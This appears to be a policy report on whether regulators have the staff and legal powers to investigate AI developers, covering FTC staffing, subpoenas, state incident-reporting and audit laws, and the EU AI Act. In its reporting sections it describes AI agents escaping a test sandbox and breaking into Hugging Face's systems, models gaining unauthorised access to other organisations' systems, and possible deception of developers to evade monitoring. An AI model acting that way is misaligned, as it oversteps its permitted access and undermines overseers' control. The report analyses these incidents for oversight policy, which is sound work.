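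Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Congress in 2025 that about 1,100 people was a healthy staff size. According to the reporter Jody Godoy, he said that his predecessor had hired more staff than the agency could afford and that the agency now spent less effort on writing rules. A year later he asked for more money, justifying the request to MLex (2026) by citing the cost of lawsuits and the need for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals, but not technologists.

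The FTC's 2027 budget request includes 1,183 positions, about half of them (583) for consumer protection. Those 583 include 71 in the privacy division, 69 in advertising practices and 38 in litigation technology and analysis. The same staff pursue robocallers, ticket sellers and gyms. Congress has also put the FTC in charge of enforcing a law that makes websites remove intimate images posted without consent, and required it to spend at least $10 million of its 2026 budget on that work.

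An FTC position costs about $239,000 a year, including benefits, and most federal salaries cannot exceed about $200,000. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which would pay for more than 400 FTC positions for a year. Few engineers get offers like that, but companies will usually outbid an agency by a wide margin for someone who has trained large models. OpenAI employs several thousand people, more than the FTC has to cover the whole economy.

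### Technologists at the FTC, the CFPB and the states

The FTC opened an Office of Technology in 2023, and the agency's *Bureau Directors* lists Ian Mason as the office's acting chief. The FTC says its technologists support investigations and include specialists in machine learning and data science. The 2027 budget request gives no separate headcount for them, so it is unclear how many remain.

The best available guide to the size of the FTC's Office of Technology is the 2023 hiring plan. The FTC had only nine technologists before the office opened, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*. Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* reported that the agency intended to hire about 12 more, roughly doubling the total, which suggests a team of about two dozen. The FTC argued that it could not "rely solely on a case-by-case approach to engaging experts".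 In January 2025 the office published a staff report on the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, the subject of the 2024 6(b) orders (FTC, 2025).

Some of the office's staff lost their jobs two months later. The dismissals also affected the bureaus for competition and consumer protection, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025). The office has had three chiefs since the start of 2025. Digital Watch's *FTC names new technology chief as leadership shifts* reported that Jake Denton, a former Heritage Foundation researcher, replaced Stephanie Nguyen. Mason then replaced Denton.

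The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) lost around 20 technologists in early 2025, according to Lauren Feiner's article in The Verge, *The technology team at financial regulator CFPB has been gutted*. The agency can still send a lender a civil investigative demand about its credit model, but it has fewer people who could understand the response.

The attorneys general of California, New York and Texas run large offices, but total headcount is a poor measure of their capacity to examine a model because it includes staff who do unrelated work, such as collecting child support in Texas and running forensic laboratories in California. A better measure is the number of engineers and data scientists an office can assign to a single consumer case. New York has a research and analytics department whose data scientists work on investigations, while many smaller states would have to hire outside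 experts.

### The skills a model investigation needs

| Skill | What investigators use it for | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineering | Loading logs into a database and checking that they are complete | Staff discover missing fields after the deadline for objecting |
| Model testing | Writing prompts, running each one many times and grading the replies | The company's own tests are the only ones |
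| Secure computing | Storing conversations, and perhaps weights, safely | A leak harms users and gives companies a reason to resist the next demand |
| Statistics | Choosing samples and calculating margins of error | The agency overstates how common a harm is |
| Expert testimony | Defending the method under cross-examination | The judge excludes the result |

Few people have all five skills. An agency could manage with a small permanent team to handle the data and write the demands, and a testifying expert hired for each case. It needs the permanent team early, because someone must notice within a few weeks that the logs are about to expire.

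The FTC has had particular trouble keeping its security staff. During 2025 it lost its deputy chief information officer and deputy chief information security officer, among others. Its chief information officer, Mark Gray, who was also its chief data and AI officer, has since left, according to GovCIO Media's *FTC CIO Mark Gray Departs After 6 Years*. Gould also recorded a surge of suspected leaks in 2024 and early 2025 that had subsided by spring 2025, and announced an audit of how the agency protects sensitive information. A developer fighting a demand for its model weights could cite these problems in court. Supervised testing on the developer's own computers would avoid this objection.

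### Borrowing expertise

Outside testing worked well in the FTC's case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53%, according to the FTC. Testing such a detector takes only an account and a set of texts whose authors are known. Testing a chatbot for harm to teenagers is harder and more expensive, and Gould's office has listed expert costs as a management problem since 2018. The FTC now requires its lawyers to budget for each case and justify hiring outside experts. Its competition bureau used its own staff as experts in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025.

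Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem than cost in cases against leading developers. Many of the people who can test an advanced model have worked for a developer, own its shares or need its permission to study its systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, does not take payment from developers for evaluations but has accepted free access and computing credits. If the FTC is also investigating METR, as Capelouto and Gold report, the agency could hardly present METR as a neutral expert on OpenAI.

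An expert may be too gentle on a company whose goodwill they depend on, or too harsh on a rival of their employer. Before hiring experts, the agency should require them to disclose pay, shares, credits and access agreements from any developer, since the company's lawyers will ask about these ties anyway. The pool of experts is small, so an agency may still have to accept someone with old ties to the industry over someone with no experience of large models.

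University researchers can sometimes supply evidence that regulators lack. In 2014 a team at West Virginia University tested diesel cars on the road and found that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. California and federal regulators pursued the discrepancy until the company admitted in 2015 that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. The team had little money but could rent the cars, whereas researchers who test chatbots rely on accounts that the developer can close. They also generally cannot see records that a company produced under a civil investigative demand (CID) unless the agency hires them and binds them to secrecy, which may prevent them from publishing.

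States work together through the National Association of Attorneys General, which trains staff and coordinates joint letters. In August 2025 the association wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on behalf of 44 attorneys general about chatbots and children. The letter proposed no specific enforcement action, and the association cannot take any itself. The June 2026 subpoena to OpenAI went further because one state could issue it on behalf of a coalition.

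Pooling staff and tools works best while the states are gathering evidence, since one engineer can load the data for everyone. Pooling is harder when the states disagree about what to do next. Florida, California and a group of eight states have each gone to court against OpenAI at different times. OpenAI has to defend itself in several places, but each state may also need its own experts.

The FTC and the states have another reason to work together. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited the FTC's power to recover money, the agency has brought cases with states whose laws allow refunds. By the end of 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia had joined its suit against Uber over subscriptions (Mufarrige, 2026, *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*). In a case against a group of car dealers, Maryland will administer the refunds (FTC, 2026, *Testimony of the Federal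 Trade Commission*). A similar partnership in a chatbot case could combine the FTC's technologists with a state's power to seek money.

The federal government also has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. An enforcer could use the same method on a chatbot. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's help because anyone can download them, but it has relied on voluntary agreements to test unreleased American models. Developers would have less reason to sign these agreements if they expected CAISI to pass the results to the FTC. CAISI's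 tests have also concentrated on capabilities and security, so an enforcer would need to add tests for sycophancy or false advertising.

Software can help agencies review the documents they obtain. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York approved the use of software that learned from lawyers' decisions to sort about three million emails. Language models can now do similar work with less training, and the FTC has won a $14.6 million federal grant to build a data analysis system. Staff still have to check the software's work. In AI cases, many of the best tools come from the companies under investigation. An agency that sent Anthropic's internal messages to a service run by OpenAI would be giving them to a competitor. It could avoid this by running an openly available model on its own computers, but that takes engineers.

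### Political control

An agency's capacity also depends on who decides what its staff work on. Congress gave the FTC five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* reports that he told them their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". Both sued, but Bedoya later dropped out to look for other work.

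A lower court ruled for Slaughter, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from removal at will. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that the limits on removal violate the separation of powers (Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners*, 2026). A third commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had departed in November 2025, leaving only Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, according to Steptoe.

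The FTC told its inspector general in advance that such a ruling would not affect its daily operations. This is probably true, because the agency had already worked without Slaughter for months. In April 2026 it also told senators that it often served as "the tip of the spear" for the administration's priorities, a description that an independent agency would have avoided.

A minority commissioner at the FTC can read the confidential file and, by dissenting, tell the public what the majority gave up, as Ferguson did with the Rytr order in 2024. When the FTC settled with OkCupid in 2026, it had no minority commissioners left to dissent, and the main public objection came from a member of Congress, Lori Trahan.

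The FTC's AI priorities have changed between administrations and within the current one. Soon after the agency set aside the Rytr order, *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (Krawiec, 2026) linked its approach to the president's support for AI development. The policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026 concerned alleged political bias, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). By October the agency was demanding records of safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zweifel-Keegan's opinion piece from that month, *A view from DC*, contrasts Ferguson's Rytr dissent with the agency's newer position that companies answer for what their AI agents do.

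Presidential control makes enforcement harder to predict, though the October demands show that it does not always protect AI companies. A company that expects a friendlier FTC after the next election has a reason to delay. Changes of priority also discourage specialists from joining, since an engineer who leaves a private company to build a testing team may find two years later that the agency no longer wants one. State attorneys general are less exposed to a change of president, but most are elected and have their own political priorities.

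### Is capacity the main constraint?

The Amazon case is strong evidence that a small agency can win against a very large company. In September 2025, after many of its staff had left, the FTC obtained a $2.5 billion settlement over how Amazon enrolled people in its Prime subscription, more than six times the FTC's 2026 budget. But the case concerned web pages that anyone could inspect and messages that lawyers could read, so nobody needed to analyse a model.

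In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The company agreed to explain its accuracy measures and to warn customers of harmful uses. It denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. The state could question the advertised rate because the company had published a precise number. Investigators have less to test when a company promises only "safe and helpful" answers.

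The lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies are weaker evidence of agencies' capacity. Florida and Kentucky filed early, but filing a complaint is much easier than proving it. No judge has yet decided whether OpenAI's products broke any of these states' laws. Alabama's ordinary legal staff wrote a detailed subpoena within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, but the state has not announced any findings from it.

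The New York Times case is the best evidence that agencies lack the staff and tools. The newspaper and its fellow publishers could afford specialist lawyers and data experts and had a judge to enforce their requests, yet they needed more than two years to get a usable set of conversations. A state office with one data scientist could not have sustained that effort while handling its other cases.

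Ten technical specialists at the FTC's average cost per employee would come to $2.4 million a year, about 0.6% of the agency's 2026 budget. Even if computing and outside experts tripled the cost, it would stay below 2%. The FTC could afford a serious model investigation if its leaders made one a priority and found people willing to work for federal pay.

Smaller state offices have tighter budgets, so they can accomplish the most in cases about specific advertising claims. They will usually need a larger state or the FTC as a partner to show how many people a chatbot has harmed.

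## What can reporting, audit and inspection laws do that subpoenas cannot?

An enforcer usually sends a subpoena after something has gone wrong, and only if it can spare the staff for an investigation. Some newer laws require AI developers to supply information without a subpoena. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require the largest of these developers to hire independent auditors, and the European Union's AI Act lets regulators examine some models directly.

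| | Subpoena | Reporting (California, New York) | Audit (Illinois) | Direct access (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the information arrives | Weeks or months after an enforcer decides to investigate | By the release of a model; within 15 days or 72 hours of an incident | Once a year from 2028 | When the regulator asks, with or without an accident |
| Who chooses the questions | The enforcer, subject to negotiation and the courts | The legislature, in advance | The legislature sets the subject, and an auditor hired by the company decides how to check it | The regulator |
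| Whether the public sees it | Rarely, unless a lawsuit follows | Safety documents yes, incident reports no | A summary and a redacted report | Mostly not |
| Whether anyone can test the model | Perhaps, but no court has settled it | No | The law does not say | Yes, for general-purpose models on the European market |
| Cost | High for both sides | Low for both sides | The company pays | High for the regulator, which needs its own experts |

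### Incident reports in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. A consumer protection agency would rarely have a reason to subpoena information about an unreleased model before an accident.

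Any developer covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in force from 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both are much faster than a subpoena. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026. If the intrusion had been reportable, a 15-day deadline counted from that day would have ended on 5 August. Alabama's subpoena, which was quick for a subpoena, gave the company until 14 September.

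The reports are also much shorter than an answer to a subpoena. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer could fit this in one paragraph. The developer may add information later, but SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand more. New York's requirements may become stricter, because its law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department can also pass incident reports to the attorney general, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

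California's SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from the state's public records law, so the public will not see them. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not name companies.

### Why the July intrusion probably did not have to be reported

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), two lawyers compared the Hugging Face intrusion with the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in the California, New York and Illinois laws. An event qualifies only if it fits one of these descriptions:

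- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

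The statutes' definition of catastrophic risk covers only a risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. Both happened in July, but the intrusion injured nobody and its known financial cost was limited.

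Only the description involving deception could therefore apply. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's agents may have deceived the company, although public accounts did not show whether the agents tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to meet, since a break-in that did little damage is far from causing mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

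The intrusion probably fell outside California's AI law because it did too little harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only tests designed to elicit deception. An escape from any test would be reportable if it injured someone.

OpenAI announced the intrusion, but SB 53 would apparently have let it keep quiet. The law would also let a developer keep quiet about the theft of its most capable model, as long as nobody was hurt. The duty to report starts only when a company discovers an incident, and companies do not always look for them. According to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to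 other organisations' systems only when it reviewed its past tests after OpenAI's announcement.

Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the fact that a developer has to decide whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk before anyone outside has the facts to judge. They would require developers to report a wider range of incidents, including security failures that harm nobody, with a simple notice first and details later. This seems workable, since a small office could read a short notice for each of the more than 80 incidents OpenAI described to California. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

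Officials would still need to investigate under a broader definition. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first account did not answer, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had warning from similar incidents. Alabama's sixteen requests cover many of the same questions. The two lawyers argue that officials often cannot know what to ask until after a serious event, and will then need investigative powers.

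### Independent audits in Illinois

SB 53 relies on developers to describe their own compliance. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

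In July 2026 Illinois adopted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. A company might accept this more readily than sending the same files to a state office.

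The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and from agreeing to a fee that depends on the result. It does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether it would rule out an evaluator that accepts free computing credits, as METR has. The developer also chooses the auditor each year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient that an attorney general's staff do not have.

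The audit covers only the part of the Act on safety frameworks and disclosures, so the auditor asks whether the company did what it said it would do about catastrophic risk. The Act does not mention testing the model. An auditor could argue that some tests are reasonably necessary, for example to check a published result, but would have to persuade the client. Goyal and colleagues suggest that rules for audits should also specify how many queries and how much computing power the auditor gets, because for some tasks these can make up for limited access to a model's internals.

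Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The public will therefore learn more from a routine audit than from most investigations. Illinois also charges large developers for administering the Act, so it can run this system without taking money from other cases.

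### Direct access in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models that many of those systems use. It applies to American companies that offer either in the EU.

For systems the Act calls high-risk, such as some used in education, hiring or courts, national authorities can get full access to the documentation and to the training and testing datasets, remotely if necessary. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk. Authorities can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and have found other tests and documents insufficient. Under EU product safety law, they can also inspect a company's premises without notice. These powers will be most useful once the duties on high-risk systems apply. EU lawmakers have delayed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt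 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

The rules on general-purpose models matter more for companies like OpenAI. The duties they impose began in August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can request documents. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model itself or with outside experts, and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American enforcer who wants to test a model has to argue that terms such as "tangible things" and "merchandise" cover it.

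The EU powers might not have helped much with the July intrusion. The Act does not cover research, testing and development of a model before the company puts it on the market, and the more capable of the two models involved was unreleased. The Act would apply more readily to the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers that sign Europe's voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI has, are also expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, even if no one was injured.

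European regulators face much the same staffing problem as American ones. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for, and that dividing the work between national authorities and the AI Office could slow oversight. American enforcers might benefit from what the Europeans find, because the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

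### The federal bills

Hashim and colleagues describe three main proposals before Congress as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The original bill would have required transparency reports and independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards.

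Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would change the developer's incentives as well as the information the government receives, because answering the licensing authority slowly would delay the launch. A company that answers a subpoena slowly can keep selling its product in the meantime.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties,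 and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators on site could see a failed test the day it happened, without relying on the company to report it. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so they could not help with an incident in 2027.

### What subpoenas reach that the other routes miss

Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under an existing consumer protection statute 30 days after the company announced the intrusion. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and some of its duties will not apply until August 2028. A legislature also has to predict which facts will matter. Lawmakers in three states tried to define the incidents they would want reported, but the first widely known case of AI agents breaking into another company probably did not meet their definitions.

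The state reporting laws are limited to catastrophic risk. They do not require a developer to report that its chatbot flatters delusional users, gives dangerous medical advice or misuses health data, all of which state investigators and lawsuits have raised. An attorney general can ask about any of these if they bear on an unfair or deceptive practice. The laws also cover only models above a computing threshold, and a harmful companion chatbot can run on a much smaller model.

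A company decides what to include in its published safety report, so the report will rarely mention that an engineer objected to the release, or that managers changed a threshold after a model failed a test. Auditors may see some of this material, but they can only describe it in a report that the company redacts before the public or the state sees it. A subpoena can require the company's internal messages and, in many states, testimony from the people who wrote them.

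Subpoenas can also reveal how selective a company's disclosures have been. According to California, OpenAI told state investigators of roughly three times as many incidents as it had made public, and this fuller count did not come from a reporting law.

### How a disclosure law strengthens a later subpoena

SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike in an ordinary deception case, the attorney general does not need to connect the statement to consumers. A large developer also violates the law if it breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

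A state with such a law would not have Alabama's difficulty in connecting internal tests to consumers. Suppose a developer states in its framework that staff monitor every test of a model's hacking ability in real time. California's attorney general could demand the monitoring records for each test, and their relevance would be obvious. If the records showed that someone had disconnected the monitoring, the state would have evidence of a violation even if no agent had escaped.

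Disclosure laws also create records that an investigator can ask for by name. A developer that redacts a published document must explain why and keep the unredacted information for five years. An incident report commits the company to a date and an account of events, which investigators can compare with its staff messages. In Illinois, the audit report must list the people involved and describe the information they reviewed, so the attorney general will be able to learn from it whom to question and which files exist. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in investigations. The company must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The state routinely receives only the redacted version, but the Act says it does not limit rights under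 other laws, so the attorney general could try to subpoena the rest.

Whistleblower rules may produce the most useful records. California requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and to share those reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An executive would then find it hard to deny knowing about a warning. California also protects safety staff who take such concerns to the attorney general. The fifteen states that wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 could only demand that it protect its employees.

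A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. It might replace "staff monitor every test" with "staff monitor tests where appropriate", which an investigator would struggle to prove false. SB 53 discourages this a little, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An investigator could then ask for the messages in which staff discussed the change.
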